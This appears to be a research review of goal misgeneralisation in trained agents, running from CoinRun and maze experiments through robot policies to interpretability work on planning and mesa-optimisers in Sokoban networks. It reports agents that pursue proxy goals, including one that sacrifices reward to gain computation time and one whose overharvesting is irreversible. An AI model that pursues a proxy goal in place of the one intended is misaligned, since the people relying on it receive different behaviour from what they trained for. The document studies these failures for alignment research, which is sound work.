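In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it at a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

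An agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than an invisible one, so it did not ignore the coin completely. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has memory. Their agents' average reward over ten training runs was almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. The failure is therefore not limited to PPO or to agents without memory.

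When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at collecting coins wherever they were. An agent that missed every one of those coins would have lost, on average, at most 0.2 of a possible 10 points per level, but this was enough to favour going to the coin. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20 per cent of the level, and their agents then collected coins anywhere.

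### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent may have learned to go to the end of the level, to move right, or to head for the tall wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested these possibilities separately for the actor, which chooses the actions, and the critic, which estimates the reward still to come.

Researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they traced which pixels most affected the estimates, they found that the end wall affected them at least as much as the coin did.

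They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. An actor that pursued what the critic valued would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The actor had learned to move right rather than to stay at the wall, which the critic had learned to value.

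In training, these two proxies led to the same behaviour because a solid wall stopped the agent at the point the critic valued most. PPO uses the critic only during training, so the critic's estimates could not correct the actor during the test. If training had continued in the new levels, the drop in the estimate beyond the wall would have discouraged the actor from walking through it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an actor might misgeneralise even if its critic had learned the true value of every state.

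In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and tried several rules for deciding when to ask. With rules based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. These results are evidence against the idea that the agent sees the coin but prefers the end of the level.

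If so, CoinRun fits Shah and colleagues' definition less clearly, because an agent with no representation of coins would probably need more than a little tuning to collect them. CoinRun would still meet Langosco and colleagues' definition.

### The cheese in the corner

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to a random square, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

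They also trained agents with the cheese at a random place in a region around the corner, and widened this region in steps, up to size 16. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, randomising the coin's position in 2 per cent of levels made a large difference. This is probably because the coin could be anywhere in those levels, whereas cheese near the corner still rewards a mouse that goes to the corner and then looks around.

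In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. The cheese's distance from the corner, together with its walking and straight-line distances from the fork, predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance mattered even among mazes with the same walking distance, which suggests that the mouse was drawn to cheese it saw nearby.

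Mini and colleagues also found that, at one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly map the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing these channels' values with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze.

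This network therefore recognised the cheese and often went to it, so saying only that it learned to go to the corner omits much of its behaviour. Mini and colleagues describe it as having several goals and pursuing one or another depending on its surroundings. Their result may not apply to an agent trained with the cheese always in the corner square. Their mouse was trained with the cheese placed within a five-by-five region, so it had to find the cheese over the last few squares. If the position had been fixed, it could have earned full reward without learning what cheese looks like.

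### A yellow line or a yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. They then tested it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to get there. Position can't explain this result, because the goal moved around throughout training.

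The training reward doesn't determine which choice is correct. The agent misgeneralised if the designers wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow things.

The agent may have learned colour rather than shape, but some of its apparent preference could have come from not seeing the line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent sees it. This made the line invisible about half the time, and the gem only about a fifth of the time.

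To remove this difference, they redrew both objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes of graphics processor time instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000. The first 100 differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

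A computer stores a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking in either the red channel or the green one. Against a black background, a red line doesn't show up in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel sees only the gem. An agent that relies on the red channel has the same trouble with a green line.

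Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by giving agents a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore comes from an arbitrary choice of colour channel, though other causes may explain the remaining variation.

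A larger set of 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, included some rare exceptions. For example, only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who trained only a few agents would probably never have seen this behaviour.

### Keys that became a goal

In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest. It earns reward only for opening chests, so a key is useful only for opening one. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio for the test.

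In a test level with, for example, six keys and three chests, three keys are enough, but the trained agent went out of its way to collect all six before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying, instead of opening the remaining chests.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. The agent may instead have learned to collect all the keys before opening chests, which had worked well when keys were scarce. The two descriptions predict much the same behaviour in these levels. Chasing the pictures of keys fits the first better, since an agent that had only learned to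 collect keys before opening chests would have moved on to the chests once no keys were left.

Collecting extra keys does not by itself reduce the agent's discounted reward much. With the discount rate of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, opening a chest 20 steps later lowers the chest's value by only 2 per cent. But the agent's reward in the test was much lower than in training, so either it often failed to reach the remaining chests, or the test levels had fewer chests that it could open.

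### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues tested what happens when an agent runs for longer than it did in training. They used Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

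In one experiment, some agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, others in episodes of 100 or 200, and all were then tested for 200 steps. In the first 25 steps there are nearly always monsters left, so an agent that values shields for their own sake does well. Later in an episode, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters. The 25-step agents then kept collecting shields, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents, which had sometimes been in an environment with no monsters left during training, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents.

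Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which point its performance had stopped improving, so lack of practice doesn't explain the difference. The 25-step agents also had the relevant information, since they had received reward for apples and never for a shield. But their misgeneralisation was only partial. They collected some apples after the monsters had gone, and Shah and colleagues place their goal somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present.

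### An agent that cut down all the trees

In Tree Gridworld there are no separate training and test phases. The agent lives on a ten-by-ten floor, earns 1 for each tree it chops down, and keeps learning without ever starting again. The floor holds up to ten trees. When *n* are left, the chance that a new one appears at the next step is

$$r=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

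| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.09 | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

An agent that leaves most of the trees standing can keep chopping at a good rate indefinitely, while one that cuts down the last tree has almost nothing to chop for a very long time.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely hit a tree, so there were usually ten trees, and any improvement at chopping brought in more reward. As the agent's skill grew, trees became scarce, which it had rarely encountered before, and it kept chopping when only one to three were left. Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the floor at once, and most of them lost all their trees. After a long period of almost no reward, the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone. By the end, it hardly chopped when there were six trees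 or fewer and chopped much more readily when there were seven or more. In other experiments, where no tree could return once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

Shah and colleagues say that the agent's experience before the crash fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible", and that it had learned something too close to the second. Their account is compatible with calling this ordinary trial and error, since an agent that has never seen a shortage can't know its effects. The agent's own competence caused the distribution shift, so continuing to train an agent while it acts doesn't remove the problem. If its first mistake is irreversible, the agent may have no further opportunity to learn.

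### Following a misleading partner

The agent that follows a partner between coloured spheres comes from *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted an agent that could watch somebody else do a task once and then do it alone. The agent has to go round the spheres in a hidden order, in either direction. With five spheres there are 24 possible orders, so a random guess is right one time in 12. The agent gets a reward of 1 for whichever sphere it visits first, 1 for each correct sphere after that, and −1 for each wrong one.

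During training, the agent shared part of each episode with an expert bot that knew the order. The bot was absent for the rest so that the agent would learn to remember the route. Over 1,000 trials, every complete circuit the trained agent made went in the direction the bot had shown it.

Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds with five spheres, using 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. They report that when paired with the expert, the agent did about as well as the expert itself. When paired with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere next, it scored far below an agent acting at random. Under the game's rules, following such a bot through ten spheres gives a score of 1 − 9 = −8. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent continued on a wrong route even after the bot that showed it the route had left.

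The agent could observe these penalties, but it had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had no chance to learn that a partner might be wrong. Other parts of the training also encouraged it to rely on the partner. It had to practise predicting the partner's position, and the training program adjusted the difficulty of the worlds to keep the partner's demonstrations useful.

It is also unclear whether the agent could have done the intended task. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it couldn't find the order when no bot was present. If it also lacked this skill when the bot was misleading it, this would be partly a capability failure by Shah and colleagues' own definition, unless a little tuning would have supplied the skill. Tuning might have done so, since in a simpler world with four spheres and no obstacles, a similar agent learned first to follow, then to remember, and finally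 to work out the order by experiment.

### Robots that reach for the usual object

In robotics, the closest recent parallels to these founding experiments with games come from *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, so only Shah and colleagues' broader definition directly applies to them.

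*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports an experiment much like the one with the moved coin. Researchers changed only the instruction, naming a different object that the robot could see and reach. They recorded which object the robot approached separately from whether it completed the task. In a simulated benchmark and with real robots, the policies mostly still went for the original object and handled it successfully.

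However, a robot that replays a memorised movement would do the same, because the original object had not moved. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found some evidence of such replaying. When researchers took away a bottle of salad dressing, the robot closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood, which looks more like a fixed habit than the pursuit of a goal. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

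The evidence for a proxy goal is better in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where researchers varied which of two objects was on top. The model Being-H0.5 succeeded every time when the instruction asked for the top object, and 95 per cent of the time when it asked for the red object and that was on top. It failed when asked for the bottom object or the blue one, often taking the upper object instead. A learned goal of taking the upper object would explain these results well. The paper also describes a capability failure. If "red" had always been paired with a downward movement and the red object was now on top, the two cues could cancel out and leave the robot standing still.

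Some of these policies may have partly lost the ability to find the object they should reach for, as Trinh and colleagues suspected of the CoinRun agent. According to *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), training a model only to predict movements gradually weakens the link between words and images that the model started with. Even with a single object on the table, the resulting robots grasped it almost regardless of whether the instruction named it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) compared three robot policies with the vision-language model they came from. When researchers moved an object, only one of the three policies showed a shift towards it like the original model's.

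The evidence from driving is less direct, because a car that fails to brake for a hazard isn't skilfully pursuing some other goal. In a standard example, recounted in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a car learns by imitation and can see the brake light on its own dashboard. The light is on whenever the human driver is braking, so the car may learn to brake when the light is already on, rather than when there is something in the road. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes this kind of error as an open problem.

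In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined driving policies, some of them trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The policies drove well overall, but in near-collisions they often failed to predict in time where nearby vehicles would go. Correcting those predictions inside the network led to safer plans, which suggests that the failures came from a gap in skill rather than a wrong goal.

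There seems to be no equally clear demonstration yet of goal misgeneralisation in agents that train inside a *world model*, a learned simulator of their surroundings. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that world models predict poorly when behaviour serves a new goal, even if the individual states and actions are familiar. These prediction errors could mislead an agent that plans with the model, but the benchmark doesn't test which goal such an agent would learn.

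### Cases built to fail and cases found by accident

Langosco and colleagues built all four of their game environments to show goal misgeneralisation. Other researchers had already proposed two of them, the cheese maze and Keys and Chests, as ways of producing it. Monster Gridworld and Tree Gridworld were also built for this purpose. In a reply under *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah described from memory how much work building the two took. In early versions of Monster Gridworld, the agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Other agents never learned to plan a path properly. Tree Gridworld began as a never-ending version of the same game. The agents typically failed even to collect shields, and the researchers eventually removed the shields. They also tried many other ideas that didn't work well enough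 to publish.

Among the reinforcement learning examples, only the agent with the misleading partner needed no such adjustment. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes its behaviour as something the researchers "didn't design". Someone still had to think of replacing the expert with a bot that went the wrong way.

In Pong, too, a misleading cue arose without anyone altering the training environment. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that agents which easily beat the computer's paddle couldn't return the ball once that paddle was hidden. In 100,000 frames of play, the heights of the ball and the opposing paddle had a correlation of 99.6 per cent, so an agent could use the paddle to tell where the ball was. The paper compares this with CoinRun, but it isn't a clear case of goal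 misgeneralisation, because an agent that can't return the ball has lost its skill.

Estimating how common the problem is requires knowing how often training fails to distinguish a proxy from the intended goal, and how often an agent then learns the proxy. The constructed experiments provide no evidence about the first, because the researchers designed the training that way. They provide some evidence about the second, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several random seeds in each game. But this evidence comes from environments that researchers chose, and sometimes adjusted, because they expected agents to learn the proxy. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their examples provide little information about how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice.

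*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) points out that robot benchmarks typically keep each object in a fixed place or a small area, so a policy can succeed by learning where things are. Larger collections of data don't necessarily solve this. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces similar errors to collections that were not designed to cause them but combine many separate datasets, each with little variety and very different from the others.

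Shah and colleagues suggested changing features that stay fixed in training and measuring what fraction of them cause goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later reproduced goal misgeneralisation in randomly generated gridworlds under a standard training method. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to test whether how an agent was trained predicts the goal it will pursue.

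## What decides which goal an agent learns

When two goals earn the same reward in training, which one the agent learns must depend on something else, such as the design of the network, the agent's earlier training or chance. Some researchers have trained many agents to test whether training history predicts their goals. Others have looked inside individual networks for what steers their behaviour.

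### Twelve goals and 298 agents

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young trained agents in eight-by-eight mazes, each containing a coloured shape as the goal. The shape was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in red, blue or black, which made 12 possible goals. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Each step that didn't reach the goal incurred a penalty of 0.1.

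Twelve agents trained on a single goal for 3 million steps with PPO. Another 96 were copies of these agents that trained for 3 million more steps on a second goal, which was always red or black. A further 190 trained with a distractor in the maze, an object that had no effect on reward. There were 298 agents in all.

To test the agents, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, if either. They added green objects and two new shapes, none of which had been part of a goal. This gave 24 objects and 276 pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. An agent trained on red crosses might, for example, have to choose between a blue cross and a red ring. The test measures how agents make a choice much like the one in Hubinger and colleagues' thought experiment about red doors.

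The agents' choices might have been incoherent. An agent could prefer blue crosses to red rings, red rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to blue crosses. To check for this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73 per cent of cases, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Guessing would have been right half the time. Training had not rewarded the agents for being consistent across pairs.

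An agent can have consistent preferences simply by heading for whatever looks most like a red cross, because that likeness ranks all the objects in a single order. The agents also ignored much of what they saw. On average, objects scored lower than reaching nothing at all, though agents whose goals had included a wider range of colours and shapes pursued more objects.

### Salience, persistence and order

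Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. But the agents had no general preference for shape. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to the other options, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses, even after 3 million steps without either. This is not very surprising, because the second stage never penalised the agent for going to a blue diamond.

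If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on another red shape before red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. An agent that already goes to red things needs to learn little more to reach a red cross. The learning curves support this explanation. Performance often fell when the goal changed, but for some agents it did not fall, because the new goal had a feature that they already pursued.

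Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could greatly change what an agent valued at the end, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network with ten numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them.

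An object is a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. The entries for its own colour and shape are 1 and the rest are 0. A ten-by-ten matrix *S*, the same for all agents, converts *w* into a value for each feature, and the value of an object is the sum for its colour and its shape:

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw.$$

If the goal is the only object in the maze and has value *v*, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is σ(*v*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). If the maze contains two objects with values *v*₁ and *v*₂, the predicted probabilities of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the ratio e^(*v*₁) : e^(*v*₂) : 1.

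Simulated training adjusts *w* to increase

$$J=\sigma(v)+\tau\,h(\sigma(v)),$$

where *h*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is the *entropy* of the outcome, which is largest when success and failure are equally likely, so it prevents the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Without a distractor, each step of training changes *w* by

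$$\Delta w=(1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,S^{\top}\phi.$$

The change is zero once *v* reaches 1/τ. Until then, training on a goal changes each feature's value in proportion to that feature's entry in *SS*ᵀφ. The matrix *SS*ᵀ therefore describes how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another.

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to the choices of all 298 agents: 55 entries of *S*, the constant τ, and one starting value for all the entries of *w*. They obtained τ = 0.698, so training stops when the goal's value is about 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches the goal 81 per cent of the time.

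With the fitted numbers, a red cross starts with a value of −1.38, which means the agent has a 20 per cent chance of reaching it. In the first step of training, 1 − τ*v* is 1.97 and σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) is 0.16. The matrix multiplies their product by 12.57 for a red cross, so the value rises by 3.96, to 2.58. This overshoots, and the next steps bring the value down to 1.92, 1.44 and finally 1.43. About two thirds of the total increase goes to the cross shape and one third to red.

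The same calculation can be continued through a second stage, starting from the values at the end of the first:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | −1.15 |
| Red ring | 0.38 | −0.83 | 1.06 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.43 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

After the agent has trained on red crosses alone, blue has a value of −1.05. A blue cross is therefore worth 0.57 and a red ring −1.34. From these values, the method predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first in 58 per cent of trials, the red ring first in 9 per cent, and neither in 33 per cent.

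The last two rows reproduce the effects of persistence and order. An agent that trains on red crosses and then red rings still values crosses at 1.18. It values rings at only 0.43, compared with 1.06 if it had trained on red rings alone, because red already accounts for much of the new goal's value. Reversing the order lowers the value of crosses from 1.18 to 0.44. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a bell predicts food learns little about a light later paired with the bell.

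### How well the predictions fit

Brown and Young compared the method with simpler versions of it. They measured the error of each by its *KL divergence*, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly:

| Method | All agents | Agents left out of the fitting | Fitted on one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Both stages at once, ignoring order | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
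| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so knowing an agent's latest goal isn't enough to predict its behaviour. The most impressive result is in the last column, where the method predicted the effects of a second stage without any examples of one.

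For comparison, Brown and Young also fitted the value of each feature directly to each agent's choices, using 2,980 parameters, and got an error of 0.125. Latent policy gradients uses 57 parameters and achieves about 89 per cent of the direct fit's improvement over assuming equal chances.

The method handles order less well. Ignoring order barely increases the error, although order clearly affected some agents. Brown and Young suggest that order explains little of the overall variation and that their equations may not fully capture its effects. The method is also worse at predicting which object an agent prefers than its headline accuracy suggests. It is right in 87.7 per cent of clear cases, but this falls to 79 per cent when the calculation leaves out the chance of reaching neither object.

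Another limitation is that Brown and Young trained only one agent on each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had different preferences even when only the random seed differed, and no method based only on the sequence of goals could predict those differences. Brown and Young reply that many of their training histories are near copies of one another with the colours or shapes exchanged, which serves some of the same purpose as repeated runs. The near copies help to establish the average effects, but they don't show how much a second agent with exactly the same history would differ.

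### Why colour won in an earlier maze

In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Much of that preference came from how the agent saw the objects, since the shrunken picture or the colour channel it relied on could hide the line. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the finding that shape usually matters more than colour.

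The background probably also influenced which colour channel Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents learned to use. In textured mazes, the agents responded quite differently to red and green lines. When the researchers trained and tested new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the two colours were much more alike, even though the goal and the reward had not changed.

In Brown and Young's mazes, every object occupied a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and the agent saw the picture at full size. Red, blue and green each used a single colour channel, unlike yellow. Brown and Young's network also differed from the one in the earlier experiment. Image-recognition networks of the same general type tend to classify objects by shape, which may partly explain their result.

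The fitted matrix suggests that it is better to compare the experiments by how strongly each feature drives learning than by whether agents follow shape or colour. Its entries for that strength are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for both pluses and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. A diamond is a weaker cue than red or blue in these mazes, and a thin line in a shrunken picture may well be weaker still. Both experiments are compatible with an agent learning whichever feature its network can most easily pick up. That makes it hard to predict an agent's goal without knowing a good deal about its network and what it sees.

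### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Mini and colleagues looked for the goal inside the network of the mouse that was trained with cheese near the top right corner. After training, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how close the cheese was. This is a problem for any method that gives each feature one fixed value, such as latent policy gradients. Brown and Young's tests average over many mazes, so they would not reveal that an agent's preference depends on distance.

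The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process a picture in small overlapping patches. Changing one number in one of the 11 channels that track the cheese often redirected the mouse, even with real cheese elsewhere in the maze. But this control was only partial. To measure it, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the mouse at each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path there, so that long paths would not score lower merely for being long. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The mouse was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

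In another experiment, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between its internal numbers in the two cases. Subtracting this "cheese vector" while the mouse was in a maze made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, often as though it could not see the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. They built a similar vector for the corner by comparing the maze with a copy whose top right end was higher up. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

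These edits are much stronger evidence about the mouse's goals than its behaviour alone. They show that part of the network represents where the cheese is, that this representation affects where the mouse goes, and that attraction to the corner is at least partly separate. But they don't show that the mouse plans a route, because a network could steer towards a marked location using learned turning habits, without considering where each turn would lead.

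### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The best evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In the version usually used for training, the agent loses 0.1 reward for each step and gains 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

The networks in these studies use a design called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It carries a memory from step to step and usually passes information through three layers three times before each move. It is *model-free*, which means its designers did not give it a simulator of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. However, it solves more levels when given a few extra steps to process the puzzle before it starts, which suggests that it might have learned to plan.

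In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that a network has learned to plan. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For every square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network's internal numbers contained information about its future moves that was not easy to read from the board.

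The predictions for all the squares together usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed after running into an obstacle. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate, as one would expect if the network were improving a plan.

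To test whether the network acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player had a short and a long route, and another 200 in which a box did. The network normally chose the short route. They then changed its internal numbers so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and show the first move of the long one. In the layer where this worked best, the player took the long route and solved the level in 98.8 per cent of cases, and the box took the long route in 80.6 per cent. With random changes of similar size, the rates were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

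The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. This timing is weaker evidence than the edits, because many abilities improve together in training. Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates its plans is also weaker, because it comes mostly from examples in which the network seemed to abandon a bad route.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in a network they trained themselves. Their probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. The player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles came in the first few steps of a level, and the plans improved faster during them than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the network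 to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

The network apparently learned to give up a little reward to gain time to compute. This is a modest example of an instrumental goal in a trained agent, and it resembles the better thinking that Omohundro expected agents to seek. But like the hiders' locking of ramps, it could be just a habit.

### How the network builds a plan

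Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. They labelled the network's 96 channels by hand and found 59 that held parts of a planned path. A high number in a "right" channel at a given square means that a box or the player will move right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels.

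The network builds a path roughly as follows:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Learned connections between neighbouring squares extend these marks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They go straight on where possible and turn where they must.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
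4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested this account by changing the parts it describes. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both paths stayed active. When they made the path-extending connections 1.4 times stronger, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. They studied one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others.

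### Has anyone found a mesa-optimiser?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained network that is itself an optimiser. Behaviour alone can't establish whether a network is one, so the consistent preferences of Brown and Young's agents are not evidence of mesa-optimisation.

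A probe that predicts future moves isn't enough either, because it may pick up information that the network never uses. In the Sokoban network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024, a probe predicted the player's movements fairly well, but using it to change the network altered the player's next move as intended in only 7 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for box movements. Good evidence for a mesa-optimiser would identify the alternatives that the network considers, the process that chooses among them, and the objective it uses. It would also show that changing each has the expected effect.

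In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser and that this settles whether mesa-optimisers exist. There is good evidence for two parts of their case, that the network holds several partial paths at once and that competition between them decides which survives. Their conclusion goes further than that of the 2024 paper, which shares some authors with theirs. The earlier team looked for a value attached to each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search by comparing the values of complete plans.

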